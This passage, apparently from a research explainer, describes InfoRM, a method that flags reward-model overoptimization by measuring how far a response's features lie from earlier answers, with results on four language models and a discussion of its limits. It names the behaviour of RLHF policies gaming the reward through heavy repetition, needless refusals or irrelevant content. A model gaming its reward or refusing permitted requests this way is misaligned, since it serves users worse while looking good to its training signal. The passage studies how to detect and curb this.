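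If the earlier answers follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. In the two-feature example, 61% of ordinary answers would lie farther away than the first answer, and only 0.03% farther than the second. InfoRM flags an answer if this share is below 1%, which with 128 features means a squared distance above about 168.

The method worked across 15 datasets and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 flagged answers as overoptimized when they showed heavy repetition, needless refusals or irrelevant content. The flagged answers lay much farther from the earlier ones than normal answers did. With an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping at that point gave better policies than training to the end with a KL penalty.

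InfoRM can also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward. The table shows how GPT-4 judged the responses to harmlessness prompts against those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Language model | InfoRM alone, wins–losses (%) | InfoRM with distance penalty, wins–losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9–28.4 | 42.8–16.1 |
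| Mistral 7B | 37.6–32.9 | 45.2–20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7–37.8 | 33.9–27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1–27.3 | 42.1–18.8 |

InfoRM alone lost to the simpler method on two of the four models, but it won on both with the distance penalty. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM won clearly even without the penalty.

These results may not hold for a head on a reference model's hidden states. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to overoptimized answers. A developer could train InfoRM's compression step on top of a frozen backbone, but Miao and colleagues did not test this. The detector also flags answers for being unfamiliar, not for being wrong, so it could miss a false claim in the policy's usual style. GPT-4's criteria wouldn't have counted such a claim as a failure either.

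Miao and colleagues explain the penalty using a linear head on fixed features. Many sets of weights fit the preference data almost equally well, and they disagree most about unfamiliar answers. The lowest score that any plausible head would give is

w · s − c × distance

where w is the best-fitting set of weights and c grows with the uncertainty about them. Penalizing distance therefore amounts to trusting the most pessimistic plausible head. Asghari and colleagues use the same kind of disagreement to decide which answers to label.

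The derivation assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent, which isn't true when they answer the same prompt. A feature such as the topic varies widely across prompts, so the distance treats it as familiar, even though same-prompt pairs can't determine its weight. For a head trained on pairs, calculating Σ from the pair differences would be better, because they show directly which comparisons the labels cover.
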